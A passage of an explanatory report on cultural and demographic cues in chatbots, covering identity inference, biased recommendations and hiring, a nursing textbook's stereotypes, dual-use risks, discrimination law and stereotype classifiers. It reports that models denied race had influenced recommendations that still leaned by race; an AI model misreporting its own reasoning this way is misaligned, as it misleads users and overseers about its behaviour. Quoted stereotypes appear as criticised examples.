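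The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because few real users would raise six stereotyped subjects in a row, and information that a probe can find in the activations need not influence the reply. Gender stereotypes did change Gemma's answers to indirect questions, and the share of answers in which the stereotyped gender appeared rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. Racial stereotypes mostly changed the model's activations rather than its answers.

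### Recommendations and denials

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied advice with larger consequences, sending seven models about 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations from imagined White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. A request could state the user's race, mention something the models associate with a race, use a dialect, or reveal nothing about race. They then looked up the share of students or residents at each recommended place who belonged to the user's group.

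Stating the user's race had the largest effect on the recommendations. Mentioning an interest or organisation associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had hardly any. Each model was then asked whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that three of the models recommended to Black users.

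| Model | No identity revealed | Identity revealed, influence denied | Identity revealed, influence admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |

The denials were wrong on average, because the accompanying recommendations still leaned towards the user's race, though only by a few percentage points. When the influence of race was large, the responses usually mentioned it. They did so almost every time a non-White user had stated their race, but at most 7.7% of the time when the request only hinted at it. Users who reveal their race unintentionally are therefore the least likely to be told that it affected the recommendations.

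### One identity, several answers

Two studies from January 2026 compared different cues for the same identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, written so that race and gender should not affect the answer. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit note, and measured how much each signal changed a model's answer to each request.

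How a prompt conveyed a user's race affected the answers more than which race it conveyed. The changes in answers correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but at only about 0.66 across types of cue for users of the same race. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured.

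Part of the explanation is that dialect also changes the grammar of a request, and an earlier conversation also adds length and subject matter. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers varied more with dialect than the other models' answers did. Correcting how a model identifies the user would not remove such a difference.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues. This is compatible with the results of Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated only the changes that the cues caused. Weeber and colleagues correlated the full answers, which depend mostly on the question. For example, a model that recommends a doctor for chest pain and not for a paper cut will do so whatever the user's name is.

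Weeber and colleagues also found that the choice of cue affects whether groups seem to get different treatment. They checked 24 combinations of task and attribute (age, gender or race). Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in one combination, real past conversations in nine, and explicit statements by the user in 20. Names had much stronger effects in the study by Pawar and colleagues, probably because they used questions about food and clothing rather than salaries and medical claims. If so, a name matters most when the question is about culture, which is also when a system is most likely to add a cultural assertion to the prompt.

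### Gift advice for Jun

Suppose Jun has a Japanese first name, grew up in São Paulo and now lives in Toronto. He asks a chatbot what to bring to dinner with a friend's parents. The collection includes assertions that hosts in Japan put a wrapped gift aside to open later and that hosts in Brazil open it at once. The table shows what a system might do if it relied on a single cue.

| Cue | Culture chosen | Likely effect on the reply |
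|---|---|---|
| The name Jun | Japan, or perhaps China | Jun should wrap the gift carefully and not expect to see it opened |
| A prompt in Portuguese | Brazil, or perhaps Portugal | He should expect the hosts to open it in front of him |
| A stored note that he cooks ramen | Japan | The Japanese advice, now and in later conversations |
| Earlier messages about miso soup | Japan | The Japanese advice for this conversation |
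| His location | Canada | Advice about Canadian dinners |
| "I grew up in Brazil" | Brazil | The Brazilian advice |

MANGO's software would avoid the first error at the retrieval stage because it hides names before searching. But the model that writes the reply still receives the name and can add Japanese customs by itself. If the question contains no other cue, the closest assertions about gifts may come from any culture. Since MANGO covers Japan heavily, Jun could get the Japanese advice even if the system had never received his name. A system that restricts retrieval to one region, as *CultureConverse* does, avoids this only if it picks the right region.

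Even a correct guess about Jun's culture may not help, because the hosts' customs are what matter. If his friend's parents are Korean, all six rows lead to the wrong assertion, including the one based on what he said about himself. Asking Jun who the gift is for would be more useful than asking where he is from.

### The case for guessing

People seldom state their culture before asking a question, so a system that relies on users to do so will mostly give generic answers, which also have a cultural slant. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a standard survey of values and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. With no culture specified, five models were closest to the United States. When the prompt specified France, all eight were still closer to the United States than to France. The measure seems crude, since GPT-4 and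 Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, but a lean towards American values was the most common result.

The cultural slant of a model's answers depends on the subject. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, models that had no information about a user mostly declined to guess the user's country. When they did guess, they most often chose the United States, yet they gave measurements mainly in metric units. Pawar and colleagues found that when the prompt contained no name, suggestions about food, clothing and traditions drew most often on Japanese and Indian culture.

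Generic answers also suit some users better than others. In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get recommendations that matched it. This is partly because a list that mirrors a mostly White student population will match White users best, but it still disadvantages anyone who wants a different list.

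Guessing also becomes more accurate when a system combines cues. Suppose a chatbot has equally many users raised in Japan and in Brazil. The name Jun is 50 times as common among those raised in Japan, and writing in Portuguese is 1,000 times as common among those raised in Brazil. If the two cues are independent within each group, the odds are 1,000 to 50 that a Jun who writes in Portuguese grew up in Brazil, a probability of about 95%. The paper on inferring cultural context gives a formula for using such a probability:

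P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) · P(B | X)

Here X is the conversation, y is a possible answer, and the sum runs over every background B the user might have. Each background influences the answer in proportion to its probability. Injection is cruder because it puts the assertions at the top of the list into the prompt in full and omits the rest.

Knowing a user's country doesn't guarantee good advice. Jeripity Venkata compared the models' advice with surveys of what people in each country believe. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria, even though nearly all the prompts named a country or used its language. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more group-oriented than the survey, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes. These gaps are approximate because they depend on converting survey questions about matters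 such as divorce into scores for advice. If the result for Japan is right, identifying a user as Japanese could make the advice worse.

### Asking, correcting and leaving culture out

A developer who wants the system to rely only on what users say about their identity can remove names and locations from the prompt, but not the language or the topics. A stated identity can also influence answers too much. Weeber and colleagues found the most differences between groups when users stated their identity, even in tasks where identity shouldn't matter. A user who mentions growing up in Brazil while asking about a rash may not want a Brazilian answer.

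Asking is the better choice when the answer varies between cultures and a mistake would be costly. Let p be the probability that the system's best guess is right, L the harm if it is wrong, and c the nuisance of a question. The chatbot should ask when

(1 − p) · L > c

When a user asks about a temperature, the harm from guessing the wrong culture (L) is small, because the reply can give both Celsius and Fahrenheit. When a user wants a gift for a future mother-in-law, it may be worth asking which culture applies even if the system is 95% confident. None of the experiments on cues measured how users respond to such questions, so the right value for the burden of asking (c) is unknown.

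Letting users see and correct a stored profile would help fix errors that persist across conversations. ChatGPT users can already ask what it has stored about them and have items deleted. But according to Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, it also draws on insights from past chats, and OpenAI's help pages don't explain how it selects them. Assumptions that a model forms during a conversation are harder to correct because they exist only in its activations, with no entry to delete. Asking the chatbot about them is unreliable, because models rarely named or acknowledged such assumptions in the experiments.

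Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct these assumptions by steering the model with a vector taken from the probe. Steering towards the user's stated identity worked well, but steering towards "no information" did not, and answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. If this also holds for nationality, a correction such as "I'm Brazilian" would be easier to enforce than a request to assume nothing.

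Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, train a model to apply culture only where the context calls for it. They use pairs of items, such as the Korean drink sikhye and espresso, and two kinds of sentence. "A representative Korean dessert drink" calls for a Korean item, while "Alone at home, drinking" does not. Each item e gets a score in context c:

s(e | c) = log P(e | c) − α · log P₀(e)

P₀ is the original model's probability for the item with no context, so the subtraction offsets the advantage of words that are common everywhere, and α sets how much of it to remove. With e₁ as the local item and e₂ as the foreign one, training reduces two main losses:

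L_cue = −log σ((s(e₁ | c) − s(e₂ | c)) / τ)

L_neutral = ((s(e₁ | c) − s(e₂ | c)) / κ)²

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and τ and κ are scaling constants. The first loss applies to sentences with a cue and falls as the local item's score rises relative to the other item's. The second applies to neutral sentences and is smallest when the two scores are equal. A third term keeps the model's behaviour in neutral sentences from drifting.

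With *CoCoA*, the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the Western item despite a local cue fell from 43% to 24% across four models and ten language settings. In neutral sentences the share was 50.2%, almost an even split. By contrast, a method designed to remove social bias made Llama 3.1 8B favour Korean items with or without a cue, cutting the share in Korean from 47.0% to 20.8% in sentences with a cue and from 49.4% to 21.8% in neutral ones. *CoCoA* lowered scores on five standard tests of general ability by at most 0.38 percentage points.

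In these tests, the model fills in blanks, the alternative is always a Western item, and the cultural cue is either explicit or absent. A chatbot would also have to handle weak cues and write whole replies. The method doesn't count language as a cue, so a neutral sentence in Korean should leave the model equally likely to choose sikhye or espresso. That would protect a foreigner who writes in Korean, but it would discard information that is correct for most people who do. A model trained this way might leave Japanese customs out of a reply to Jun about a spreadsheet, but the training would not help with the gift, where someone's culture is relevant and the system has to find out whose.

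## How can cultural statements lead to discrimination, and why are they called dual-use?

If a chatbot wrongly assumes that Jun was raised in Japan, he gets poor advice about a gift. The same mistake does more harm when an employer, a nurse or a lender relies on the answer. Most evidence on such harm concerns biased models in general rather than cultural statements added to prompts. The closest precedent for a list of cultural statements that professionals consult is a page in a nursing textbook.

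### Demeaning replies and worse service

A reply can demean people without anyone making a decision about them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a model writes above the search results using material from the web, produced an example in August 2026. Tangermann and Christian report in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026) that they typed "I'm alone with an African" after a Reddit user noticed the problem. The summary told them to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that a search about a Briton led to the suggestion of a cup of tea.

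Google admitted on 20 August that such results were "not what they should be". The story spread in France three days later, when the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches (Saliou, 2026, *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*). The summary recommended that a woman alone with an Italian enjoy his charm and trust her intuition if she felt unsafe, but it gave a woman alone with an Algerian the police number in case she felt in danger. By 26 August, the same searches returned neutral replies or requests for context.

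Saliou also tested the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three responded more favourably to the Western nationalities she tried than to several African ones, and all three presented Roma as dangerous. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026) links the episode to *StereoTales*, the study of stories by 23 models. The comparison is fair because in both cases a model produced a negative association unprompted. But neither case involved stored cultural assertions. The stereotypes in the search summaries could have come from web pages or from the model itself, and outsiders cannot tell which.

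Users get worse service when a chatbot misleads them or turns them away more often because of their background. There is some evidence that injection can cause this. When Tonga and colleagues gave MANGO's assertions to three small instruction-tuned models, the models became less accurate on questions about Arab countries. The answers got worse for the people the assertions were supposed to help, even if none of the replies were insulting.

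### Jobs, health care, loans and courts

Hiring is the area with the most evidence. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked fourteen models whether to invite job candidates to a phone interview. The two candidates in each of 24,024 pairs had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. GPT-3.5 invited only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (510 / 24,024). Every model released since 2024 either had no significant gap or favoured the Black candidate, by up to 3.01 points.

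GPT-3.5 also wrote MANGO's assertions. A developer who adds them to a newer model's prompts gives that model an older model's generalisations, which it may have been trained to avoid. It is unknown whether this affects decisions, and a bias about American names is weak evidence about the quality of a sentence on tipping.

The direction of a bias also depends on the decision being measured. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that combined two genders with six ethnic groups, including Arab applicants, whom such studies usually omit. The models estimated higher salaries for men in every comparison, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whereas most of the newer models in the interview study favoured women. Part of the salary gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and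 "empathetic" for women. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

Neither study added a statement about a culture to the prompt. Suppose a recruiter's system included the statement that people in country A play down their achievements. A model could use it to read a modest application more generously, or to conclude that the applicant lacks ambition. Researchers could test which happens by adding the statement to half of a set of identical prompts. The surrounding text can also affect a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), whom Keita and colleagues cite, found that simple instructions against bias failed once prompts included realistic context, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

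The evidence for other decisions also comes from labels and dialects:

- **Health care.** Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models the same emergency cases with different descriptions of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as wealthy, and mental health assessments more often for some marginalised groups.
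- **Lending.** In a mortgage experiment by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024), Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than White applicants for the same approval rate. Better predictions don't guarantee more equal treatment either. Gao and colleagues cite work by Fuster and others (2022) in which more accurate credit models widened the differences between racial groups.
- **Policing and courts.** Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models were more likely to suggest convicting hypothetical defendants who spoke African American English. They tested speech samples, not the systems that police or judges use.

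### Do people act on a model's stereotypes?

Many organisations have a person make the final decision, which protects applicants only if that person resists bad advice. Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with recommendations from a simulated AI that preferred some racial groups. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants without recommendations chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. A statement about a culture would probably have less influence on its own, because it is less direct than a recommendation to hire someone.

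An experiment on gender is closer to injection because its designers put the stereotype in the prompt. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional student, either male or female. Some worked alone, some used Llama 3.3 70B with a neutral prompt, and some used the same model with a prompt that steered it towards stereotypically male or female careers. A classifier then measured the share of sentences that described independent or goal-directed behaviour. The table shows this share in plans for male students minus the share in plans for female students.

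| Help available | Gap in participants' essays | Gap in essays by the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | – |
| Model with a neutral prompt | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Model with a stereotyping prompt | 0.242 | 0.343 |

The stereotyping prompt doubled the gap found in unaided essays, almost entirely because participants described women as less independent. The neutral prompt may have reduced participants' own stereotyping. But the stereotyping prompt gave the model instructions rather than information. Participants also had to consult the model at least three times, so some may have copied its wording, and the essays don't show what participants believed.

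Other experiments suggest that beliefs can change too. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Williams-Ceci and others (2026) in which a writing assistant moved people towards the position it expressed, mostly without their noticing. That study was not about cultural stereotypes, and nobody seems to have tested whether people think differently about a nationality after a chatbot repeats a cultural assertion to them.

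### A nursing textbook's advice about pain

Pearson's 2014 textbook *Nursing: A Concept-Based Approach to Learning* had a section called "Cultural Differences in Response to Pain". The section was evidently meant to help. According to *People Are Freaking Out Over 'Racist' Theories In Nursing Textbook* (2017), it told nurses to approach each client "with cultural competence" and then listed beliefs and behaviour by ethnic or religious group.

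In *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2018), Harper's reprinted some of the entries. According to these entries, Chinese patients might avoid requesting pain medication so as not to distract the nurse from more urgent work, and Filipino patients might refuse it because they see pain as the will of God. Jews "may be vocal and demanding of assistance", and "Blacks believe suffering and pain are inevitable".

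The entry about Chinese patients shows how useful advice can become a stereotype. A nurse who knows that some patients hesitate to ask can offer pain relief to everyone who might need it. But if the nurse expects Chinese patients to hesitate, he or she may mistake a refusal for politeness when the patient is worried about side effects. The entry about Jews describes a way of expressing pain as a character flaw. The entry about Black people omits even the word "may" and attributes one belief to hundreds of millions of people on several continents.

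In October 2017, a reader called Onyx Moore posted the page on Facebook. Mic's *Pearson issues apology for publishing racist theories about treating pain* quotes Moore's objection that the groups are internally diverse and overlap, so a nurse would not know which entry to apply to a Black Jew or a Black Muslim. Retrieval has the same problem, because software that picks the closest assertion will add one or both entries to the prompt without resolving the conflict. Moore's more serious objection, reported in Pain News Network's *Nursing Textbook Slammed for Racist Content on Pain*, was that such assumptions encourage nurses to ignore what the patient tells them.

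Some readers defended the page. One quoted in The Mighty (2017) thought it made staff aware of different perspectives on pain and sickness. Pearson apologised within days and removed the section from current and future editions. The company said that cultural attitudes to pain are an important subject but that it had presented them "in an inappropriate manner". A University of Alabama blog noted that the page had been in print for about three years and wondered how many teachers and editors had read it without objecting.

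None of these reports links the page to a patient who received worse care. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) provide indirect evidence that such beliefs may affect care. White medical students and trainee doctors who believed false claims about biological differences, such as that Black people have thicker skin, rated a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's and recommended less accurate treatment. Those beliefs were about biology rather than culture, and the study did not show that they caused the difference.

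### Cultural humility

Almost twenty years before Pearson's apology, two American doctors, Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García, described the problem in *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (1998). In their account, a Latino doctor remarked that a Latina patient seemed to be in great pain after surgery. The patient's nurse dismissed the remark because a course in cross-cultural medicine had taught that Hispanic patients express more pain than they feel.

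Tervalon and Murray-García objected to treating a culture as a body of facts that a professional can master. They define cultural humility as a lifelong commitment to examining one's own assumptions, correcting the power imbalance between doctor and patient, and working with communities as partners. In practice, the doctor asks patients what an illness means to them and treats them as the authority on it.

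Culture may also have nothing to do with the problem. *Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) describes a Mexican man in California who often missed clinic appointments for his HIV-positive son. The staff suspected he had different cultural beliefs about the disease. He understood HIV well, but he drove a bus at night for low pay and had no time to bring the boy in.

A chatbot could apply this approach by using an assertion to decide what to ask. For example, if its prompt includes the assertion that some patients don't ask for pain relief, it can ask users from any background how bad their pain is. This still requires some knowledge, because a nurse or chatbot without information about this reluctance may not ask. It also gives patients the extra work of explaining themselves. The larger difficulty is that humility depends on reflection over years of practice, while a chatbot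 with a fixed model and a fixed list of assertions will repeat the same mistake with every user until a developer changes the model or the list.

### Respect, insult and manipulation

The harm from the nursing page was accidental. Nguyen and colleagues also had deliberate harm in mind when they called cultural knowledge a "dual-use technology", one that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. They warn that people can use it "to reinforce stereotypes, and discriminate", but they give no examples.

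To avoid offensive gestures, a chatbot needs information about them, but someone who wants to insult a group can use the same information. Knowing whom a community trusts helps a health service choose a speaker for a vaccination campaign, but also helps a fraudster choose whom to impersonate. American regulators use the term "affinity fraud" for investment scams that exploit trust within religious or ethnic groups. An employer who knows about a group's diets, holidays and dress can provide suitable meals and leave, or can guess an applicant's religion and reject them.

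Raphael Patai's *The Arab Mind* (1973), a book of generalisations about Arab culture, was used to teach American officers about the region, and an instructor recommends it for that purpose in the foreword to a 2002 edition. In *The Gray Zone* (2004), the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the book had also helped to spread the idea in Washington that Arabs are especially vulnerable to sexual humiliation. He connected this idea with the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib during the Iraq War. The case is disputed, as his account relies partly on unnamed sources and does not establish that the book influenced the guards.

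There is no comparable public record of anyone using MANGO or a similar collection to insult, profile or defraud people. This is only slightly reassuring, because an employer who used such a collection to reject applicants would have no reason to mention it.

Removing stereotypes from a collection would reduce accidental harm more than deliberate misuse. A harasser who wants to offend someone needs accurate information about taboos, just as a polite visitor does. Developers who want to prevent misuse therefore have to consider who can use the collection and for what, as well as whether its contents are true.

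### Does a public collection add to the risk?

The case against publishing a collection of cultural statements holds only if people could misuse it, publishing it would make harm easier to cause, and withholding it would prevent more harm than it causes.

A collection of cultural statements gives very little extra help to one person who wants to insult a cultural group. An insult doesn't need to be accurate, and anyone can get the same kind of statements from a current model or a travel guide. Generating all of MANGO's assertions about Japan would cost about three dollars at its average cost per sentence.

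Scale and structure matter more to organisations. Because each MANGO entry names its group in a separate field, a company could automatically match entries with the nationalities in its customer records. Using the downloaded collection also bypasses a possible safeguard. A chatbot's operator can refuse a hostile request or notice thousands of them from one account, but cannot monitor a downloaded file. This advantage is limited because people can also generate a new list by running open models on their own computers.

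The most important thing a dataset adds to a stereotype may be apparent authority. Nguyen and colleagues call MANGO's contents "high-accuracy assertions", but the score behind this (1.53 out of 2 on average) reflects whether crowdworkers found them plausible as cultural knowledge, not surveys of the cultures. A manager might be embarrassed to justify a decision with a prejudice but willing to cite a research dataset. There is little direct evidence on how much such labels matter. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) found signs that people told that statements might come from an AI kept this in mind during a second questionnaire that did not mention authorship.

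Publishing cultural statements also makes it possible to correct them. Moore could photograph the nursing page, and Pearson could see which sentences to remove. The people who found the problem in Google's search summaries could compare results but could not look up the cause. Members of a group can search a public collection for entries about their group and object to them. If researchers kept such collections secret, companies could still generate private ones cheaply, and outsiders could not check them.

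Openness is only a partial remedy, because corrections don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Even so, the argument for restricting use is stronger than the one for restricting publication. A statement about modesty in a culture does far less damage on a public website, where the person it affects can at least read it, than in a system that ranks job applicants.

### What the law covers

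Discrimination law can apply even when a generalisation is accurate. Los Angeles required its female employees to pay more into their pension fund than men because women live longer on average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled against the city because many women do not outlive the average man. Title VII, the law at issue, also prohibits employers from discriminating by race, religion or national origin, so an employer could not defend rejecting an applicant from country A by proving that most people there are modest.

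European law similarly prohibits unequal treatment based on racial or ethnic origin in employment, health care, education, and access to goods and services. A 2015 case concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six metres above the ground, out of residents' reach, in a mostly Roma district. The EU's Court of Justice said that reliance on stereotypes about Roma could indicate direct discrimination. It also allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to bring the claim, because the same measure had harmed her.

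The EU's Racial Equality Directive does not cover different treatment based on nationality. Most cultural collections label their assertions by country, so a company might argue that its system considers citizenship, not ethnicity. That defence would be weak if the system had guessed the country from a name. British law avoids this problem because its definition of race includes nationality. It also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to belong to a group.

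Software companies may be liable as well as employers. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Data protection law becomes relevant when a system links a statement to a person. A stored note that a user is Japanese is personal data, while a sentence about tipping in Japan is not. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, except under conditions such as explicit consent. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to sensitive information that can be inferred from other data, in a case where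 a partner's name could reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a system that inferred Jun's ethnicity from his name might need his explicit consent. Using his location to suggest Canadian table manners would be easier to justify, because it doesn't have to reveal his ethnicity.

The GDPR also restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. In 2023, the Court of Justice applied this rule to a credit score on which lenders relied heavily. A recommendation that recruiters follow nine times out of ten might be covered too. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using nationality as a risk indicator when checking childcare benefit claims.

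The EU AI Act bans companies from using biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to sort individuals by inferred race. The ban does not cover guesses from names or written messages. The Act also bars police from relying solely on a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also prohibits AI that causes significant harm by exploiting people's vulnerable social or economic situation, and its explanatory text mentions ethnic and religious minorities.

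Other uses are legal but classed as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, decisions on access to public health care, and several kinds of police work. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A chatbot that gives advice about gifts is not high-risk, but a system that used the same model and cultural assertions to screen job applicants normally would be.

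## What can stereotype datasets and classifiers detect?

A developer using MANGO could try to remove its stereotyped assertions before deploying the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a stereotype classifier, a model that labels text as stereotyped or not, could help. They did not build one, but they cite four datasets that others could use to train one: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoQueer and a corpus on gender bias. These datasets were created for other uses, mainly measuring the biases of language models.

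### The four datasets

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy published StereoSet in 2021 to test language models for stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), American workers on Mechanical Turk received a term such as "Arab", "girl" or "doctor" and wrote a context for it with three continuations: a stereotyped one, one that counters the stereotype, and a meaningless one. A model fails the test if it usually assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped continuation than to the one that counters the stereotype.

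CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia and colleagues (2020), consists of 1,508 sentence pairs, also written by American crowdworkers. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other, usually because it names a disadvantaged group where the other names an advantaged one. Nationality is one of its nine categories.

The other two datasets do not concern national or ethnic culture, so a classifier trained on them would learn nothing about Bedouins or tipping. Felkner and colleagues (2023) based WinoQueer on stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people reported about themselves. Its 91,080 sentences repeat these stereotypes with different names and identities, and include matching sentences about straight people. Dinan and colleagues (2020) labeled the text in their gender corpus as masculine, feminine or neutral, with separate labels for the speaker, the person addressed and the person discussed. A "feminine"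 label doesn't mean that a sentence is stereotyped.

### Flawed items

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two other benchmarks. It found that many items did not make clear which stereotype they tested or why it was harmful, and that others had simple errors of language and logic.

In *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025) quote a StereoSet item about film producers. Its stereotyped sentence is "The creepy people are usually in the movie business", and its supposed opposite is that creepy people usually volunteer to help the elderly. Neither sentence mentions producers, and the second is insulting to volunteers. Other items describe a country or a book instead of people. According to *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), many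 such items strongly violate StereoSet's definition of a stereotype as a generalised perception of a specific group.

These faults matter more for training a classifier than for comparing two language models, because the classifier learns whatever predicts the labels. *Reinforcement Guided Multi-Task Learning Framework for Low-Resource Stereotype Detection* (2022) identifies another problem. People asked to write a stereotype about a given group tend to state it bluntly, and the opposites they invent are contrived sentences that hardly anyone would say. A classifier trained on them may not recognise a stereotype in ordinary conversation, so the researchers added annotated Reddit discussions.

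For *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025), three annotators relabelled 5,012 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Their agreement on which sentences were stereotypes was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, while MANGO's raters reached only 0.29 on a similar measure. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people probably agree more easily on sentences that someone wrote as stereotypes than on a model's remarks about customs.

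### Stereotypes about nationalities and regions

Several later datasets are closer to cultural assertions. For SeeGULL (2023), language models generated candidate stereotypes about nationalities, and people from many parts of the world judged which ones were real. SeeGULL Multilingual (2024) extended the method to other languages. SHADES, by Mitchell and colleagues (2025), collects stereotypes that speakers of different languages know from their own societies. Indian-BhED, by Khandelwal and colleagues, covers caste and religion in India, which American datasets largely omit.

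| Dataset | Size | Languages | Who judged the items | What the label means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeGULL | 7,750 stereotypes about 179 groups | English | Raters in the region concerned and in North America | People recognise the association as a stereotype |
| SeeGULL Multilingual | Over 25,000 stereotypes | 20 | Raters in 23 regions | The same, for a given country and language |
| SHADES | About 300 stereotypes | 16 | Native or fluent speakers | Speakers recognise the statement as a stereotype in their region |
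| Indian-BhED | Just over 200 sentences | English | A small group familiar with India | The sentence links a caste or religion with a trait that stereotypes ascribe to it |

A positive label in these datasets mostly shows that a stereotype exists in society. It doesn't show that the raters believe the stereotype, or that the stereotype is false or harmful. The label also depends on who the raters are. SeeGULL's raters in North America and those in a group's own region often knew different stereotypes about that group.

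Shejole and Bhattacharyya include this dependence in their definition of a stereotype as (T, R, A, C), where T is the target group, R a relation, A an attribute and C the society that holds the belief, as in (Russians; look; armed and dangerous; United States). A label without C is therefore incomplete. For MANGO's 11,000 cultures, a developer would have to decide which societies' stereotypes to count, and no dataset records what any society believes about most of them.

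Other regional datasets use social media posts, which sound more natural than sentences written for a dataset. *Stereohoax* contains conversations about racial hoaxes, meaning false reports of crimes by immigrants. Annotators marked the stereotypes in them and found that people discredit immigrants differently in different languages. *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) includes a Spanish dataset, DETESTS-Dis, designed for training classifiers on annotators' disagreements as well as their shared judgements. That would suit cultural assertions, on which raters disagree a lot. But angry posts about immigrants have little in common with the polite, encyclopaedic sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote for MANGO.

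### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

In *HEARTS*, King, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one of the best-documented stereotype classifiers on 57,201 English sentences. The sentences come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, with additions based on WinoQueer and SeeGULL. About a third are stereotypes, and the rest are neutral or nonsensical sentences, many of them about the same groups.

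Training starts with ALBERT-V2, a small language model that has already learned general English. The software feeds it four fifths of the labelled sentences and adjusts its parameters until its output, a probability between 0 and 1, is close to the labels. The researchers then test it on the remaining fifth. If the probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the model flags the sentence. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more stereotypes.

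Recall (R) is the share of stereotypes that the classifier flags, and precision (P) is the share of flagged sentences that are stereotypes. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of two such scores, one for stereotypes and one for all other sentences. The classifier's macro F1 was 81.5%, whereas labeling each sentence in this test by coin toss would give about 49%.

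King and colleagues also trained versions on only one part of the data and tested each version on every part. The table gives their macro F1 scores, with GPT-4.1 for comparison.

| Model | Tested on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs | Tested on WinoQueer sentences | Tested on SeeGULL sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs | 79.7% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Trained on WinoQueer sentences | 60.0% | 97.3% | 70.7% |
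| Trained on SeeGULL sentences | 63.1% | 66.8% | 88.4% |
| Trained on everything | 80.2% | 97.4% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1, with a prompt only | 68.4% | 58.3% | 71.3% |

Every classifier trained on a single source did worse on the other sources, in one case by 37 points. A collection of cultural assertions would be another unfamiliar source, so the scores in the high eighties and nineties do not reliably predict how well a classifier would screen it. King and colleagues cite a larger drop from Baldini and colleagues (2023), who extended a bias dataset and found that a leading model's accuracy fell from 95% to 57%.

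### What the classifiers actually learn

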